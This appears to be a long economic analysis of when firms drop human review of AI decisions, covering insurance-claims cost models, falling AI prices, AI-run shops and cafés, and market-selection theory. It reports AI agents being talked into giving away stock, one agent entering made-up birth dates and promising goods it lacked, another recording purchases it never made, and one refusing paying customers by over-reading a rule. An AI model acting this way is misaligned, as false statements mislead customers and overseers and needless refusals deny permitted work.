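Full review is never the cheapest option, but partial review can cost less than autonomy even where full review costs more. With the original software, the share of harm a firm must pay for before review is worthwhile falls from 37.5% to about 10% if it reviews only the riskiest fifth of cases. With the improved software, reviewing that fifth is worthwhile if the firm pays for more than 62.5% of the harm, but full review is not worthwhile even if it pays for all of it. A human-directed firm that is losing to an autonomous rival may therefore do better to cut four-fifths of its reviews than all of them. It would then need far fewer adjusters, and whether it remained human-directed in any important sense would depend on who set the limits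 and what the remaining adjusters could refuse.

Whether selective review costs less than full review depends on how well the screen identifies claims with preventable errors. If it flagged a fifth of the claims at random, reviewers would catch only a fifth of the preventable errors, and the cost under full liability would be $10.60 before any extra premium, more than twice the cost of reviewing everything. To cost less than full review, the flagged fifth has to contain at least two-thirds of the preventable errors.

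Yu and colleagues tested such screens on predictions of which days the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assumed that a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much as a review. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a "safe" prediction is then worth checking when its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a "warm" prediction only when its chance of error exceeds 33%. By the same reasoning, an insurer could review refusals more readily than payments if a wrongful refusal costs it more than a wrongful payment.

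Reviewing every day would have cost 1 unit per day. A fully automatic system tuned to the unequal costs cost about 0.60, and a simple rule that sent the software's least confident predictions to a person cost 0.42. A screen with six warning signals ranked the errors slightly better than the simple rule but cost 0.57 because it triggered more reviews. Two cruder screens cost more than the automatic system. A firm that adopts supervision by exception with a poor screen could therefore wrongly conclude that human reviewers are not worth their wages.

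Screens also have trouble with unfamiliar cases. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to ten other river stations, its safeguard against unfamiliar data flagged every case, so the reviewer had to check them all. Without a safeguard, a screen may let unfamiliar cases through as low-risk. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) warns that the rules for passing insurance claims to people may be brittle, and recommends monitoring borderline claims especially. After an unusual flood, an insurer's screen might send thousands of claims to three adjusters, or send them no claims at all.

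### What falling AI prices change

The break-even condition leaves out computing because both firms buy it, but the price of computing still affects how expensive the human looks by comparison. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

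Suppose a claim needs $4 of computing and $4 of human review. If computing becomes 13 times cheaper in a year, the computing costs 31 cents and review is 93% of the total. After another such year, computing costs about 2 cents and review is more than 99% of the total. A reviewed claim then costs about 170 times as much as an unreviewed one, up from twice as much at the start, although the difference is still $4.

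The exact rate at which prices fall matters little here. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to market prices. They also find that the decline for a given level of performance slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. Even at that rate, review would rise from 50% to 82% of the cost within a year.

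In some work, the cost of computing is already almost negligible. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a system in which one AI assesses a business that wants insurance and another criticises the assessment. The computing costs about 55 cents per case, which would pay for roughly 36 seconds of an underwriter's time at the $50 to $60 an hour the paper assumes.

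*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap across 44 occupations. A professional task cost $361 on average when an expert did it. The computing for GPT-5, a 2025 model, cost less than a dollar, making it 474 times cheaper. But an expert's review cost $86, and the expert often had to redo the work. With review and rework included, using the model was only 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do everything, and free computing would not have changed that figure. A model whose work never needed redoing would have been about four times cheaper, with review making up nearly the whole cost. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so firms that still review everything have probably moved closer to that fourfold difference.

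Cheap computing can change the break-even condition indirectly by making more automated checking affordable. In the underwriting system, the AI critic adds 26 cents to the cost of each case. If a similar critic halved the unreviewed error rate in the claims example, it would do most of what the adjuster does, for 26 cents instead of $4. How far such critics can replace people is less certain. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may have the same blind spots.

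Removing the human also makes very small jobs profitable. Nobody would pay for a $4 review of a task worth $1, such as comparing a household's grocery receipt with last week's prices. If no person reviews the results and the computing costs 2 cents, a firm can sell that service at a profit. Autonomous firms could then grow quickly without taking any business from human-directed ones, and acquire software, customers and data that they later use in larger markets.

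### What the condition leaves out

The condition uses an average loss of $2,000 per error and treats each claim separately, but software errors often occur together. Software that misreads an exclusion in a flood policy may do so in every claim after a hurricane, and 5,000 errors of $2,000 each add up to $10 million. Suppose this happens once in every million claims and a reviewer would have noticed the pattern in time. The expected harm of each unreviewed claim then rises by $10, which lowers the original break-even share from 37.5% to about 20%. A firm handling 100,000 claims a year would wait ten years, on average, to see this happen. Until then, the firm would estimate the expected harm at $12 per claim from its records. It might also give the disaster less weight because it can lose no more than it owns.

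Published cost comparisons have the same gap. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out catastrophic mistakes. Experts judged that about 3% of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to human work would have been catastrophic in real use.

The condition counts harm to other people only insofar as the firm pays for it. At a priced share of 20%, the original autonomous firm gains $2.10 per claim by working without a reviewer, while its customers and others bear $9.60 of additional harm. Catalini and colleagues argue that such cases will become common. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing grows, while the cost of verifying the result remains tied to human time and experience. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and it becomes "privately rational" for firms to use AI without verification. The model largely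 assumes that the two costs will diverge rather than demonstrating it, but the claims example shows that a firm can profit from a choice that causes a net loss even without that trend.

Finally, the condition describes a single moment, but review has lasting effects. The firm can use an adjuster's corrections to measure how often its software fails and to improve the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse", because experts who correct AI help train their own replacements. A firm that counts only the errors prevented today will undervalue its reviewers while they are teaching the software, and may not need them afterwards. Supervision by exception also produces skewed data, because people see only flagged claims. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims would reveal what the screen misses.

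Routine work also trains people. New adjusters in the United States start with small claims under an experienced colleague and move on to larger ones, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Insurers automate small claims first, so the loss of skill that Kulveit and colleagues expect would raise both *v* and *p*ₕ for complicated claims, where review is most valuable. An insurer could reserve some easy claims for trainees, but each of those reviews would count as a loss in that year's accounts, and a competitor could avoid the expense by hiring the adjusters once they were trained.

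## How businesses run largely by AI have performed

In the claims example, both businesses already have customers and differ only in how they make decisions. Running a real business also means choosing what to sell and finding people to buy it. Since 2025 a few companies have let AI run businesses, most of which have lost money. The best performers have been an office vending machine and a small digital business that already had customers when AI took it over.

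### Vending machines

In mid-2025 the AI developer Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic considered such a simple business a good first test of whether AI can manage economic resources. Claude handled stock, prices and orders for several weeks and at first lost money through errors such as a badly judged discount scheme, according to the AI vendor IntuitionLabs. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concluded that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in. The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of earning money.

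Wall Street Journal reporters exploited that weakness in a later trial. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* recounts that they talked the agent running a vending machine into giving its stock away, and that the business ended more than $1,000 in the red. The office shop did better in its second phase, when weeks with negative margins largely disappeared, but Anthropic concluded that its agents still needed substantial human support.

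By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying of the AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's office, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports the remark but gives no sales figures or comparison with a human-run machine. Petersson also has a product to promote, since Andon Labs now offers outsiders a platform for running companies autonomously.

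In Andon Labs' original Vending-Bench, which simulates a vending business, leading models of 2025 made thousands of dollars on average, compared with a human baseline of $844. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. Models were already beating the human score in the first simulation when the real vending machines were losing money. A good simulated result is therefore weak evidence about a real business, where customers may spend hours trying to trick the manager.

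### A shop and a café

Andon Labs next tried businesses with premises and staff. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, then gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, and asked it to open a profitable shop. Luna chose the stock, dealt with suppliers, hired staff to serve customers and move goods, and set their pay at $22 to $24 an hour. Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their pay, so their livelihoods did not depend on Luna's judgment alone.

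The shop had lost $13,000 by late April 2026, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). By September, about five months after it opened, only $60,000 of its original money remained. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and its revenue far below the cost of running the AI.

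It is unclear how much of the shop Luna ran. Petersson describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human decision-makers, but the SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. One clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a "decent manager" that was flexible about time off.

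In August, the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written the attendance policy but lost track of it, and someone had to tell it to look the policy up. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed and carried out the decision.

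Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. The company told its agent, Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details itself. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas made the food and drinks and received instructions through a messaging app.

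Mona was worse at running the café than at setting it up. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish used. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited working memory, which no longer held its earlier orders. In its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, partly on setup, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

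Seven months after opening, the café still made no profit. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as customers spent. An agent that manages a café has to keep working whether or not anyone buys coffee, so its computing is largely a fixed cost, like a manager's salary. This result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that computing costs almost nothing per claim.

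The café's losses don't show that a human manager would be cheaper. If the AI costs about $60, the revenue from ten purchases, it costs much less than a manager's daily wages. A human manager would have to attract more customers or waste less to make the café more profitable, and many new cafés with human managers also lose money.

### Fifteen new businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' latest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. It used the newest models and, unlike earlier trials, no physical premises. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on November 30, 2026. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. Andon Labs set the goal and some rules, including delivery within 24 hours and a ban on cold outreach (contacting strangers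 to sell to them). The models decided almost everything else and were supposed to work without human help.

All fifteen businesses lost money in the 77 hours of the trial. The table combines Andon Labs' figures with those in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Spending is the sum of revenue and losses, and none of the figures include computing costs.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss per business |
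|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

Astra ranked first by three-day profit by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Neon asked for less help than the others, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. The ranking does not account for the customers Astra turned away or the trouble Neon's false statements might cause later.

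Fable's result is the most informative because it made real sales, mainly of energy reports for building permits and printed funeral programmes. It turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, while Faisal puts the typical rate for human-run businesses at about 4%. At that rate, with the same prices and spending, Fable's five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 in total and lost about $14 each before computing costs. They needed a rate of about 4.2% to break even on the same basis. So Fable was not far from running a viable small business, and its main weakness was persuading visitors to buy.

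The trial lasted only three days, and few human founders would make a profit in that time either. Andon Labs also barred anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot, which ruled out much of the work that AI does most cheaply.

### Skyfall's three acquired businesses

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, avoided having to find its first customers by buying businesses that already had some. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reported in July that Skyfall would spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce business and try to double its revenue in six months. By November, Skyfall's system, Steve-001, had been running two small digital businesses for over two months and a third for a week.

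*Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. The third was too new to judge. The 3% shortfall may be a better result than it looks, because Skyfall AI says that business had declined for five years before its revenue stabilised and new customers arrived.

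Steve is a network of specialised AI agents. It builds a model of how customers, revenue and costs affect one another, uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and corrects it when the predictions are wrong. Steve can also change its own procedures. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept passing a task back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access it needed. Steve then changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

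A human owner sets the goals and writes the rules on what needs approval. Before Steve acts, software checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, with or without notifying the owner, holds it for approval or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones. The owner therefore still supervises the exceptions, although Skyfall advertises its businesses as autonomous. The trial's best result came from a business in which a person could still refuse the most important decisions.

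The figures do not show how much of the growth was due to Steve. Skyfall supplied them to promote its product, it has not named the businesses, and it reported revenue rather than profit. Revenue is much easier to raise from $1,000 to $2,277 a month than from $100,000 to $227,700, for example by spending more on advertising. The figures also cover a full quarter, which may include some weeks before Steve took over. And a neglected business might grow under any new owner who gave it attention and money.

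Skyfall could test this by buying similar businesses and having people run some of them with the same budget. No such comparison exists for the businesses it has acquired, but Skyfall has made one in a theme-park simulator game, where human players did several times better than the leading AI agents of late 2025.

### Finishing tasks and running a firm

AI does much better on single tasks than one might expect from how these businesses have performed. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

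The evaluation group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year.

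OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete, without help, the work that the company's researchers give them. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

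All three measures test work that someone has already decided needs doing. A freelance project comes with a brief and a paying client, so the Remote Labor Index mainly measures bounded AI services. Fable can match a professional on two projects in five and still lose money in its own businesses, because there it has to find customers and decide what work to do.

Running a firm also requires handling many tasks at once and remembering what has already been done. Mona could place an order correctly and still buy the same supplies again a month later. When about 25 Fortune editors and reporters sent requests to another Andon Labs agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the staff needed it. Petersson said the agent is really good when it has a single task.

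Failures also compound when one task depends on another. If a project needs three research tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, all three succeed on the first try in only about one project in ten. The agents can retry a failed task only if someone or something notices the failure, and that depends on the cost of checking.

At these success rates, firms that keep human staff are better placed to use AI labour. A freelance agency that delivered Fable's work unchecked would fall below professional standard on almost three projects in five. An agency whose staff checked each result and redid the failures could keep its customers and still save much of the labour on the rest. That advantage will shrink as success rates rise, and they have been rising quickly.

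### Companies that went back, and companies that did not

Starbucks gave up an AI system for counting stock after nine months. The system had miscounted and slowed baristas down, and the company moved to a single counting method for all its stock (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). The system ran no part of the business by itself, but the case shows that automation can increase the work it is supposed to save. Starbucks could probably drop the system easily because its baristas still knew how to count stock, whereas an insurer that had dismissed its experienced adjusters would find this harder.

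Lemonade and Allianz, the insurers described earlier, have kept their automation. Routine pet insurance claims suit software better than a coffee shop's stockroom does, because everything needed to settle them is in documents. But Allianz still sends uncertain cases to people, so its experience supports automating routine decisions but provides little evidence about whether a firm could remove the people who handle the rest.

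### How large the advantage is

None of these trials compared a human-run firm with an otherwise identical AI-run one, so they don't show what percentage of costs autonomy saves. They do suggest that most of the saving comes from having AI do the work, and much less from removing the last human decisions.

If the owner of a business like Skyfall's spends two hours a week on approvals and values her time at $100 an hour, removing her from the process would save about $10,000 a year. That is a fifth of revenue for a business that takes in $50,000 a year, but only 0.2% for one that takes in $5 million. The larger business would have more decisions to approve, but its owner could raise the limits so that only the biggest ones reached her. At that size, one bad pricing decision could easily cost more than a year of her time on approvals.

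The incentive to remove people entirely is therefore strongest in very small businesses that operate online, sell something simple and can undo their mistakes cheaply. An office vending machine shares most of these features, though someone must still fill it. Petersson thinks AI could already run a vending business alone, but that it is about two years from running a retailer like Walmart and about five from running health care, because of regulation and the unpredictability of physical work.

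These results may soon be out of date. Luna was still using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, long after stronger models had appeared, so the shop's losses are a poor guide to what current AI could do there. The online trial did use the latest models, and Fable's businesses came close enough to breaking even that selling modestly better could make some profitable. But a human-directed firm could use the same improved model, and would lose customers to an autonomous rival only if its remaining human decisions made it noticeably slower, more expensive or worse.

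## How strongly competition punishes a costlier firm

A firm with higher costs than its competitors can stay in business for a long time because its customers may not bother to switch, its profits may be large enough to absorb the extra cost, or its owners may accept a lower return. Human approval could therefore add 10% to a firm's costs and do it little harm in one market, but add only 2% and ruin it in another, depending on how quickly customers and investment move to cheaper firms.

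### Selection without intention

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) is the classic account of how markets select firms. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their managers intended. Suppose wages rise and every employer says he has left his workforce unchanged. Firms that happened to employ fewer people now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm ends up employing fewer people. A reviewer's wages are also a labour cost, so markets could select for autonomous firms even if no manager ever dismissed a reviewer.

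In Alchian's argument, a costlier firm can survive because it needs only a positive profit, not the largest possible one. A human-directed claims business that spends $45 per claim can survive beside a rival that spends $40, as long as the going price is $50. If the rival cuts its price to $44, the human-directed business would lose money by matching it.

Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, purely by chance. An autonomous firm that has been profitable for ten years may also have been lucky, particularly if its main danger is a rare disaster.

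Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter later built formal models of this kind of selection. As Dosi, Moschella and colleagues explain in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), more efficient firms in these models earn higher profits and invest them in producing more. The cheaper firm can therefore outgrow its rivals even if no customer compares their prices.

### An equation for market share

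Economists often describe this process with the *replicator equation*, which also has a long history in biology. Let *x* be the autonomous firms' share of the market and *g* their cost advantage, as a fraction of the human-directed firms' costs. Suppose that each firm gains or loses share in proportion to how far its costs are below or above the market average. The larger the autonomous firms' share, the closer the average is to their own costs, so their lead over the average is *g*(1 − *x*). Their share then changes at the rate

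d*x*/d*t* = *s* · *g* · *x*(1 − *x*)

where *s* measures how sharply custom follows cost. Growth is slow at first because there are few autonomous firms to grow, fastest when they hold half the market, and slow again when few customers remain to be won.

The ratio of autonomous to human-directed business, *x*/(1 − *x*), grows exponentially at the rate *s* · *g*. For autonomous firms to go from 5% to 50% of the market, this ratio must rise from 1/19 to 1, which takes ln 19/(*s* · *g*), or about 2.94/(*s* · *g*), years. If autonomy saves 10%, this takes about 29 years when *s* is 1 per year and about 6 years when *s* is 5. Going from 50% to 95% takes the same time. Only the product of *s* and *g* matters, so a 2% saving when *s* is 5 has the same effect as a 10% saving when *s* is 1.

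In this equation, firms with any lasting cost advantage eventually capture almost the whole market, and *s* determines only how long that takes. Switching costs and customer loyalty lower *s*, so human-directed firms lose market share more slowly. For customers who value human decisions enough to pay for them, *g* is zero or negative, so human-directed firms can keep these customers indefinitely.

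The equation also assumes that the cost difference shows up in the prices customers pay. If the autonomous firm charges the same price as its competitors and keeps its savings, customers have no reason to switch to it. It can still grow by spending the extra profit on advertising or new offices, but more slowly.

### How long inefficient firms last

Measured differences between competing firms are much larger than 10%. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010), a research review, reports that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured labour, equipment and materials. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one.

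These gaps also last. From one year to the next, a plant keeps roughly 60% to 80% of its lead or lag. At 70%, about half the gap remains after two years and a sixth after five. Syverson's explanation is that the best producer cannot serve the whole market, because its costs rise as it expands or because some buyers prefer a slightly different product. Less efficient producers can serve the remaining demand as long as they cover their fixed costs.

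A well-run firm that pays for human approval could beat a badly run autonomous one. But if human direction adds 10% to costs at good and bad firms alike, human-directed firms will fail more often. Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry studied.

Productivity affects firms' growth less than the replicator equation implies. Dosi and colleagues studied 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry of each country, productivity accounted for only 14% to 19% of the variation in sales growth. Nearly all of that came from recent changes in productivity rather than long-standing leads. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri found that more productive new US firms survived more often, but productivity explained only a modest part of the variation in closures.

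If AI services behaved like these industries, a human-directed firm with a steady 10% cost disadvantage might keep most of its customers. It would be more likely to lose them if its disadvantage grew every year, which could happen as computing gets cheaper and human review does not.

Efficient firms earn more, even if they don't grow much faster. Secchi (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, reports that efficiency differences among Italian and French firms appear mainly as lasting differences in profit. In such a market, pressure to remove human approval would come less from departing customers than from shareholders who see a competitor earning more.

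Selection will probably be stronger in AI services than in manufacturing. A factory owner needs years to double capacity, whereas a software firm can often rent more computing the same day. *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (2024) shows in a model that selection is stronger where size gives large firms a greater advantage. Claims software gives them such an advantage, since a firm that has built it can serve another thousand customers at little additional cost.

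### Rivals, entry and switching costs

The market for AI models shows how suddenly customers can start to choose by price. Developers sell access to closed models and publish *open-weight* models that anyone can download and run. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied sales through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models. Open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones that scored equally well on tests, yet they consistently processed less than 30% of the text.

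That changed in 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that closed models from the four leading US developers had 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025, 62% a year later and 23% in July 2026. In the replicator equation, this makes *s* · *g* about 0.09 per year during 2025 and about 3.4 per year in the first half of 2026. A cheaper supplier would need 34 years to go from 5% to 50% of the market at the earlier rate and ten months at the later one. Open models were already far cheaper in 2025, so something other than price must have changed, probably the quality of the cheaper models. Human-directed firms could likewise keep their customers for years, then lose them rapidly once buyers consider the autonomous service good enough.

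Although the four developers lost market share, use of their closed models nearly tripled in those six months because total traffic grew almost eightfold. Human-directed firms might likewise become a small part of a much larger market and still handle more work than before.

OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and expects large companies that have tested a model within their own systems to switch more slowly. Taboga notes that switching can mean rebuilding connections to other software, resetting access permissions and losing the history a service has built up about its user. But large savings can outweigh these obstacles. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million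 dollars.

Switching costs protect a supplier best against losing small customers. Suppose an insurer would have to spend $300,000 to move its claims to an autonomous contractor that charges $2 less per claim. It would recover the expense in 18 months if it handled 100,000 claims a year, but would need 30 years if it handled 5,000. AI could weaken this protection if software agents become able to do most of the work of switching.

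New competitors appear most easily where they can rent what they need. During 2025, the number of companies running models on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. Even so, customers did not all choose the cheapest company. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a company that cuts its price for a given model by 10% gains slightly more than 10% in usage. *State of AI* (2026) compares different models and finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. That comparison does not separate price from quality, and expensive models are often better, but it suggests that buyers with important work will pay for a model they trust.

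Trust matters most to banks, hospitals, law firms and public agencies. Taboga notes that these buyers want documented handling of their data, the right to audit and a supplier they can hold liable. A new autonomous firm would struggle to offer all this, but an established insurer could automate its decisions and keep its name, its contracts and most of its customers' confidence. Brand and trust slow all new entrants, but they protect human direction only if customers would notice its removal and object.

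### Customers who will pay for a person

If a fifth of an insurer's customers will pay enough extra to cover human review, human-directed firms can keep those customers no matter how price-conscious the rest become. Surveys suggest many people want a person to be available. The research firm Gartner (2026) asked 3,566 business and private customers about companies that use generative AI for customer service. Half said it made dealing with the company easier, but 87% said the option of reaching a human was essential.

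An autonomous insurer could satisfy most of these customers by staffing a telephone line. Gartner asked about reaching a human agent, not about who makes the decisions, and a firm can employ friendly people to explain its software's decisions. Customers of a human-directed insurer rarely see the adjuster who approves their payments. To charge more for her judgment, the insurer would have to make her involvement visible and believable, for example by having her sign each decision and take calls about it.

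How much more customers would pay for human service is uncertain. CX Dive, a trade publication, cites a survey for the insurer Zurich in which consumers said they were willing to pay more for human, empathetic service. It also cites a survey for the digital services company Ricoh in which more than four in five said they were more likely to stay loyal to companies that put human service first. But people often say they would pay more than they do, and a customer who praises human service in a survey may still choose the cheapest quote at renewal.

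The reason for the preference matters as much as its strength. In *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), Simon Friis and James Riley distinguish doubts about AI's performance, which fade as the technology improves, from objections of principle, which persist however capable it becomes. A claimant who wants a human adjuster because software makes mistakes may stop caring once it makes fewer, but one who believes a person ought to decide whether her family gets money after a fire will still want a human adjuster when the software is better at the job.

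Customers may also let software choose their insurer. CX Dive reports that nearly half of consumers surveyed by the software company Medallia expect an AI agent to deal with companies for them within ten years. Such an agent could compare every insurer's price at each renewal, which few people do now. These comparisons would raise *s*, unless customers told their agents to insist on human decisions.

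### Owners, capital and dominant firms

An owner whose firm earns 12% on sales could spend 5% of sales on human approval and still earn 7%. A family that values the firm's reputation might accept this for decades, while an investment fund that could earn 12% elsewhere would probably replace the managers or sell. Syverson describes a survey of more than 700 medium-sized firms in four countries, in which firms that had passed to the founder's eldest son were managed worse than others, but many had survived, especially in Britain and France. Firms facing stronger competition tended to be better managed. This suggests that patient owners can keep up an expensive practice only where competition leaves them enough profit to pay for it.

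An autonomous firm whose investors are willing to wait for profits, as Lemonade's have been, could also price below cost and take business from human-directed rivals before it had any real cost advantage. A firm that has an advantage cannot use it without enough capacity. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand exceeded what its computers could handle, and Taboga reports that the company had to pause new subscriptions.

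Large firms with little competition can most easily afford oversight. An insurer that handles two million claims and makes $200 million in profit a year could review every claim at $5 each for $10 million, or 5% of its profit. More generally, in the model in *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity*, higher markups (prices further above cost) cushion less productive firms.

Other sources of income also help a firm withstand competition. Around the release of Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that depend on their AI models, fell by 35% and 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses elsewhere, lost about 1%. Other news also moved share prices over those days, so the comparison is only suggestive.

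The same large insurer can make oversight unaffordable for its suppliers. Suppose it pays outside contractors to handle claims, and each contractor earns $1 per claim after spending $5 on review. If the insurer cuts the fee by $5, or demands an answer within a minute, the contractors have to give up most of their reviews or lose the work. The insurer may still count as human-directed because people approve its strategy, even though nobody approves the decisions that reach its customers. It could instead require every contractor to keep its reviewers and cover the expense, so that no contractor would lose business to another by complying.

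### Copying is faster than bankruptcy

A practice can spread through an industry without any firm closing. In Alchian's theory, managers rarely know which methods will be most profitable, so they copy those of firms that seem successful. He compares this imitation to heredity in biology.

If autonomous firms hold 5% of a market and a fifth of the remaining human-directed business converts to autonomous operation each year, autonomous firms will hold half the market in about three years. If only a twentieth converts each year, they will reach half in less than 13 years. Reaching half by winning customers with a 10% cost advantage and an *s* of 1 would take 29 years. The manufacturing data also suggest that change inside firms matters more than competition between them. Dosi and colleagues found that, in the median industry, the movement of workers to more productive firms contributed no more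 than 10% of productivity growth in any of the four countries. The rest came from firms improving their own operations.

Copying also appeals to managers because others will excuse a mistake if the whole industry made it. Alchian observes that failed innovations seem "inexcusable", while following conventional rules gives managers some protection from blame. At present, this may help keep human approval in place, since a manager who removes it and suffers a disaster will look reckless. Once most competitors have removed it, a manager who still pays for reviewers will have to justify doing so.

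Good practices can spread slowly, even within one company. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed 32,000 US manufacturing plants and found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. Autonomy may spread more easily than a management style, because a vendor can sell it as a finished product.

Imitators also copy mainly what they can see. A competitor can see that an insurer has halved its staff and pays claims within minutes, but it cannot easily see the weekly audits of randomly chosen decisions or the money set aside for errors. Firms that copy a careful autonomous firm could therefore adopt its autonomy without its safeguards.

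### Traits that nobody pays for

Selection can change behaviour even when no customer asks for the change. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, showed this with populations of 20 AI agents. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they had to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with copies of the most profitable ones, after having the model rewrite the copied instructions. The agents never learned how they were paid or that they could go bankrupt.

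In one market, each wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. They cut their writing from 309 tokens per problem to 160, and as a side effect their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

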